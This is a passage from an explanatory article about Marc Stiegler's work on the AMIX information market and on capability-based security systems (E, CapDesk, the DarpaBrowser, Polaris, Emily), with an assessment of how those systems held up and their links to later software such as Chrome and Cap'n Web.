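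None of these replies disputes what Wolf wrote about Stiegler, and Stiegler himself doesn't seem to have published one.

### AMIX

AMIX, the American Information Exchange, shared offices with Xanadu and actually opened for business. Salin wanted to let individuals sell what they knew to one another over a computer network, years before most people had heard of the Web. Walker (1989) explained the appeal to Autodesk's managers in an internal memo, *Understanding AMIX*. Newspapers, journals and online services already gave him plenty of information, but when he had a deadline he needed answers. Someone knew the answer, he wrote, but the two of them had no easy way to find each other.

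Selling answers is awkward because buyers can't judge an answer before seeing it and can't return it afterward. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chip Morningstar* (2019), Morningstar, one of the main developers, describes how AMIX dealt with this. Buyers could look up who a seller was, what else the seller had done, and what earlier customers thought. For small consulting jobs, the two sides negotiated through a structured exchange of messages, and the system tracked deliveries, transferred the money, and handled refunds. If a deal went wrong, they could take it to arbitration. According to a note to the Xanadu talk, AMIX customers were already using two-way links to review products.

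AMIX was an information market, which worked quite differently from the prediction markets in *Earthweb*. Suppose a programmer wants to use a cheap graphics library that has a 70 percent chance of running on next year's computers. If it fails, she will lose $2,000 worth of work. A safer library costs $800 more. Without advice, she should choose the cheap one, because her expected loss is 30 percent of $2,000, or $600, which is less than $800. If an expert can tell her for certain whether the cheap library will run, she has only a 30 percent chance of needing the safer one, so her expected cost falls to 30 percent of $800, or $240. The expert's answer is therefore worth up to $600 − $240 = $360 to her.

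On AMIX she might have bought that answer for $200. In a prediction market, a $1 contract on the library would trade at about $0.70, and anybody could read that estimate for free. The $200 price would depend on how much she stood to lose and how many other experts could tell her the same thing, so nobody could infer from it whether the library works. Unlike a bettor, an AMIX seller was paid for delivering an answer, as Selpha is for her reports in the novel. A seller who gave a bad answer risked only complaints and a damaged reputation.

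In his memo, Walker credits the development work to Morningstar, Randy Farmer and their colleagues, and doesn't mention Stiegler. Autodesk had a bad quarter in early 1992, its share price collapsed, and a new chief executive, Carol Bartz, decided to concentrate on computer-aided design. On August 20, 1992, Autodesk announced that it was returning its shares in both businesses, in announcements collected in its *Farewell, Xanadu* (1992). In a message to employees, Bartz wrote that "Mark Stiegler" had chosen to leave Autodesk and "officially join AMIX and Xanadu". AMIX had just opened its first public marketplace, for software tools and components. Its president was Dana Timbrook, and the announcements don't mention a title for Stiegler there.

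Wolf says that Stiegler paused briefly to help AMIX become independent, but doesn't explain how he helped. Stiegler also lobbied Autodesk hard for money to keep Xanadu going, and got a small amount. Shapiro then took over as Xanadu's chief executive, and Stiegler retired to a ranch in Arizona. He told Wolf that it had been the most frustrating experience of his career and that Xanadu had "constantly defeated me". He still went on to work with Miller on the programming language E.

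## How does Stiegler's security software work, and how well did it hold up?

Stiegler's security software gives a program the files its user picks and little else. In small trials at Hewlett-Packard it protected people from real viruses. But reviewers found many vulnerabilities in the earliest version, and the later one, for Windows XP, couldn't stop a virus from sending out the document it had infected.

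### The trouble with Solitaire

On an ordinary computer, a program can do anything the person running it can. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), uses Solitaire as an example. The game needs some memory and processor time, a window, the player's clicks and one file for the scores. The common operating systems of the time also let it delete every file the player owned, search the player's email and send spam. Solitaire probably does none of this, but an attacker who takes it over through a bug can do all of it. A virus in an email attachment or a spreadsheet macro doesn't need a bug, because the user starts it and it can then do anything the user can.

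One remedy is to give a program almost no authority, but then Solitaire can't save the score. Another is to ask the user for permission each time. The user usually doesn't know why a macro wants to run or what harm it could do, and so must choose between not getting the work done and risking the whole machine. A third remedy, sandboxing, often relies on a fixed list of what each program may use, but nobody knows in advance which files a person will want to open.

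Miller and Stiegler followed the principle of least authority, the rule that a program should get only the authority its present task needs. A program's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. A text editor needs access to one document now and perhaps a different one later, so the system has to grant authority as the work proceeds.

### Names and open files

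How much authority a program needs depends partly on how the user tells it what to work on. Miller shows this with two Unix commands that both copy foo.txt into bar.txt:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

With cp, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes on only the names of the two files. The cp program has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With cat, the shell opens the two files and passes them on already open, so cat needs no other access to the disk. Unix still runs both commands with all the user's authority, so cat is no safer in practice. But an operating system could take away the rest of cat's authority and cat would still make the copy, while cp would fail under the same restriction.

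An open file passed on like this is close to a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Some programming languages can't guarantee that references are unforgeable. In *Object Capabilities and Their Benefits for Web Application Security*, Koppmann (2021) gives the example of C, where a program can turn any number into a memory address and try to use what it finds there.

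The usual comparison is a car key. Whoever holds the key can drive the car, and the owner can lend the car by handing the key over. Most computers instead use access control lists, which record who may use each file. MadMode, a blog that cites Stiegler on this point, gives the example of a hypothetical car that checks each driver's license against such a list. If the owner's son got hurt while the owner was away, nobody could add a friend to the list so the friend could drive him to a doctor.

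Miller and his colleagues built a programming language, E, around capabilities. They began it at the company Electric Communities, which later released the code, and an online community continued the work. In E, one object can use another only if it holds a reference to it. To have object B write to object C, object A must already hold references to both, and it includes the reference to C in its request to B. B can then write to C without anyone having to edit a list of permissions.

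Stiegler wrote the tutorial "E in a Walnut", which the project's own page (ERights, *The E Language*) lists as a draft book. Chip Morningstar, the AMIX developer, called it "excellent" on Habitat Chronicles (2017), but also cited it as an example of an explanation tied to one programming language. Morningstar was writing a general introduction because Alan Karp, who worked with Stiegler at HP Labs, had complained that there wasn't a good one.

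### Opening a file in CapDesk

Miller calls Stiegler E's "most creative and prolific user" and credits him as the creator and main developer of CapDesk, the DarpaBrowser and Polaris. CapDesk was a desktop written in E, for running programs also written in E. Opening a letter in a CapDesk text editor works like this:

1. The user starts CapDesk, which gets all of the user's authority, as any ordinary program would.
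2. CapDesk starts the editor with an "installation endowment", the few things it needs every time, such as its own program files. The editor can draw a window but can't open any of the user's documents.
3. The user chooses "Open". The editor can't look through the folders, so it has to ask the powerbox for a file.
4. The powerbox, a trusted file chooser with access to all the user's files, shows them to the user.
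5. The user picks letter.txt, and the powerbox gives the editor a capability for that file.
6. The editor can now read and change letter.txt. If the editor is malicious, it can ruin the letter, but it has no way even to refer to the file next to it.

Users have to pick files anyway, and the powerbox treats that choice as permission for the program to use the file, so they never have to answer a security question. Double-clicking a file or dragging it onto a program also grants permission.

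Some programs need more than one file at a time. Miller thought email was the worst case among everyday programs because it needs both the address book and a way to send mail, which is exactly what a virus needs. He proposed dividing authority inside the program as well, so that the part that does arithmetic can't reach the address book.

To show why dividing authority twice helps so much, Miller pictures a table with a row for each program and a column for each thing it could damage. For each file a program can reach, the risk is the chance that an attacker takes over the program times the damage from abusing the file. The total risk is the sum of these products. He gives no figures because nobody knows them, but invented ones show the pattern. Suppose a user has ten programs and 100 equally valuable files, and an attacker is as likely to take over the desktop itself as any one program.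 Each file a program can reach counts as one unit of risk.

| Arrangement | Risk from the ten programs | Risk from the desktop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every program can reach all 100 files | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Each program can reach 5 files | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Each program has 5 equal parts, and each part can reach 1 of its 5 files | 10 | 100 | 110 |

In the last row, an attacker who breaks into a program gets only one of its parts. The two reductions multiply, so the programs keep one twentieth times one fifth, or one hundredth, of their original risk. But the risk from the desktop, CapDesk, stays the same, because CapDesk must be able to reach every file in order to hand them out. Once each program is down to five files, CapDesk accounts for two thirds of the remaining risk, and checking it carefully is worth more than dividing the programs further.

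### The DarpaBrowser review

The DarpaBrowser, a web browser for CapDesk, was a harder test because its renderer, the part that turns a page's code into what the reader sees, could be a malicious plug-in. The browser had to let the renderer get the page and draw it, but keep it from doing anything else. In 2002, David Wagner, a computer security researcher, and Dean Tribble, Stiegler's former colleague at Xanadu, reviewed the security of E, CapDesk and the browser. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored the review.

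Miller acknowledges in his thesis that Wagner and Tribble found "many vulnerabilities", and he describes the browser as a proof of concept that was not yet practical. He also acknowledges a weak point of the whole approach. E ran on top of Java, whose libraries weren't written with capabilities in mind, so the developers had to go through them and block whatever gave away too much authority. A single overlooked feature could be enough to let a program escape its restrictions. The developers called this process "taming", and Miller claims only that it gives "some confidence, under some circumstances".

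Finding many flaws in a first prototype doesn't show that the design is wrong, since programmers can fix ordinary mistakes. Wagner seems to have thought the approach was sound, because by 2006 he and Adrian Mettler were designing Joe-E, a restricted form of Java built on the same principles. Tribble's opinion is weaker as independent evidence, because he had worked with both Miller and Stiegler for years.

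### Polaris

CapDesk could fully protect people only if they used programs written in E, and few would have given up Word and Excel to do so. Stiegler, Karp, Ka-Ping Yee, Tyler Close and Miller therefore built Polaris at HP Labs, which confined ordinary Windows XP programs without changing the programs or Windows. Their article about it appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2006, according to *Mark S. Miller*, Google Research's list of his publications.

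Windows could already keep one user's programs out of another user's files. Polaris uses this by creating an extra user account with very few rights for each program it confines. When the user double-clicks budget.xls, Polaris copies the file into a folder that Excel's account can use, sets up a synchronizer to keep the copy and the original the same, and starts Excel in that account. When the user saves, Excel changes the copy and the synchronizer updates the original. If the user chooses "Open" instead, Polaris detects the usual Windows dialog and replaces it with a powerbox.

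A synchronizer is safer than giving Excel's account permission to edit the original. Many programs, including Word, write temporary files in the same folder as the document, so they would need rights to the whole folder. A crash could also leave the permission in place, whereas a synchronizer would stop.

The synchronizer also shows why a program's authority has to include what it can do through other programs. Excel's account has no permission to change the original budget.xls, but Excel has the authority to change it because the synchronizer copies Excel's changes to the original. A virus in Excel can therefore still wreck the budget, but it can't reach the user's other files or install itself to run again at startup.

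Each confined program also has a "petname", which the user chooses and Polaris displays in the title bar. If a macro in Excel opens a file window on top of Word, the petname shows which program opened it. Stiegler wrote a 2005 paper on using petnames against phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real one. A fake bank can copy the real bank's logo and register a similar address, but the browser will not show the private name the customer gave to the real bank. He credited Close with realizing that petnames could do this.

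### What happened in the trials

Starting in June 2005, fifteen people at HP Labs, ten elsewhere in the company and some outsiders tried the first release of Polaris. Four more people at the labs got the beta in June 2006, and there were pilot studies at George Mason University and the US Navy. The developers reported that viruses had run inside confined programs on several people's machines without harming the rest of the system. People who always browsed under Polaris found little or no spyware. One executive used Polaris for several days before the team mentioned that they had installed it.

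This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own account of about thirty people, with no comparison group. It shows that Polaris sometimes worked against real viruses but not how often it would fail. The executive's experience is good evidence only that Polaris mostly didn't interfere with the user's work.

Many games and the encryption program PGP wouldn't run under Polaris, and spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets caused trouble. People who needed a program to work normally could start it without Polaris, but a virus in it would then have all their authority.

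The protection also had gaps. Windows XP let any program send fake commands to any other program's window, so a confined virus could get an unconfined program to act for it. *Cool Tech At RSA*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, praised Polaris as simple and easy, but the page also links to a 2004 discussion of weaknesses in its isolation and suggests that other Windows features might block the attacks. The developers found a Windows feature that blocked the fake commands, although at first it also stopped people from pasting text between programs. The beta still didn't limit network access, so a virus in a document could send that document to a competitor. The team thought a custom firewall might fix this. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard had no plans to turn Polaris into a product.

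### Emily and file sharing

Stiegler also worked on Emily, a restricted form of the programming language OCaml. An Emily module can't import the parts of the system that read files or use the network, so other code has to pass it those abilities. It also can't keep changeable data in top-level variables, because that would let separate parts of a program influence each other without holding references.

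Stiegler's language Emily was still at an early stage when Miller described it in 2006. Miller had already noticed that OCaml's type system, which checks before a program runs that each piece of data is of the expected type, seemed to rule out some useful capability techniques. One was the membrane, a wrapper that lets the owner of a group of objects cut off all outside access to them at once. Miller's example of a membrane had come from Stiegler, but Emily apparently couldn't express it.

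*Not One Click for Security* (Karp, Stiegler and Close, 2009) applies the powerbox idea to file sharing. Its program, SCoopFS, checks that it has reached the right server, controls who may see each file and encrypts files from sender to recipient. The user sees none of this. They only have to choose a file and a person to share it with, because those choices determine who should have access.

### Did Google Chrome adopt these ideas?

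According to Stiegler's conference biographies, it did. Chrome certainly works on a similar principle. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, separates a "browser kernel", which deals with the operating system, from a rendering engine, which runs with restricted rights. An attacker who takes over the rendering engine should find it much harder to steal files or install malware. The DarpaBrowser had kept an untrusted renderer away from the user's files several years earlier.

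Chrome is similar to Stiegler's systems, but that doesn't show that Google borrowed from him, since its engineers could easily have got the idea elsewhere. Programmers had already divided OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, into trusted and restricted parts. Even the powerbox closely resembles the upload button on web pages, which dates from the 1990s and gives a site only the file the user picks.

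Chromium's developers have since split it into more processes. *Security for Agents*, Chromium's guide for AI agents that check the browser's code for bugs, lists separate processes for graphics and networking and potentially many for rendering. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), at Cambridge and Google, also experimented with giving the browser capabilities in the strict sense by adapting it to Capsicum, their capability system for the FreeBSD operating system.

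Miller is a better-documented link to Google. According to SourceCrypto's *Mark Sam Miller*, he was chief architect of the HP Labs group that made Polaris, then moved to Google and designed Caja. Caja let a website include JavaScript from strangers while controlling what that code could reach. It belongs to the same line of work, but its link to Stiegler is through a close colleague. Monte, a newer language modeled on E and Python, likewise descends more from E than from Stiegler's desktops.

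### Objections to capabilities

Some computer scientists argued that capabilities couldn't do what a security system must. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) reply to three such claims. One is that capabilities and access control lists are formally equivalent, so switching is pointless. A table of who may use which file can look the same in both systems at any given moment, but it changes differently. As with cp and cat, a capability system can add the right to one file at the moment the user picks it.

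Capabilities can also be taken back, despite claims that they can't. The standard method is to lend access through a go-between. If Alice wants to lend Bob a file, she gives him a small object that passes his requests on to the file, and she keeps a switch that turns the object off. Once she flips the switch, Bob can't use the object to reach the file, though he still knows whatever he has already read. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier proofs didn't account for this because they covered only who held which reference, not what the objects in between might do.

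The remaining claim, that capabilities can't confine a program designed to leak secrets, is wrong for open communication. A program that starts with no references to the outside world has nowhere to send secrets, and it can't create such references from nothing. The argument doesn't cover tricks such as signaling by how long a calculation takes, because Miller defines authority as the ability to cause effects "overtly".

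These are good replies, but they don't address how hard it is to switch. Most existing software is written on the assumption that it can open anything, and Joe-E's designers didn't expect much existing Java code to fit their rules. Because Polaris left programs unchanged, it couldn't divide authority inside them. Miller points out that Excel's square root function could still overwrite the spreadsheet under Polaris. Koppmann built a web application with capabilities and tested it against ten common kinds of vulnerability. The results were promising, but there was a smaller version of the same problem, since browsers would need new features to make the approach more secure.

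The case for accepting this drawback has probably grown stronger, because programs now contain so much code written by strangers. In 2018 an attacker slipped code for stealing bitcoin into event-stream, a popular JavaScript package for handling streams of data. In a talk listed in *awesome ocap*, a collection of links about capabilities, Kate Sills of the software company Agoric argued that least authority would have prevented the theft. A package like event-stream doesn't need network access, and without it the malicious code would have had a hard time sending anything to the thief. Miller adds in *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems* that the need for human effort has so far limited how many such weaknesses attackers exploit, and that AI is already changing this.

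Programmers can also adopt capabilities in one part of a system without rewriting the rest. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare released Cap'n Web, which lets code in a browser and code on a server pass each other references to live objects. A server can give a logged-in user's browser a reference to that user's account, and the browser can then use only that account. Cap'n Web is related to Cap'n Proto, an older system whose network protocol draws heavily on E's.
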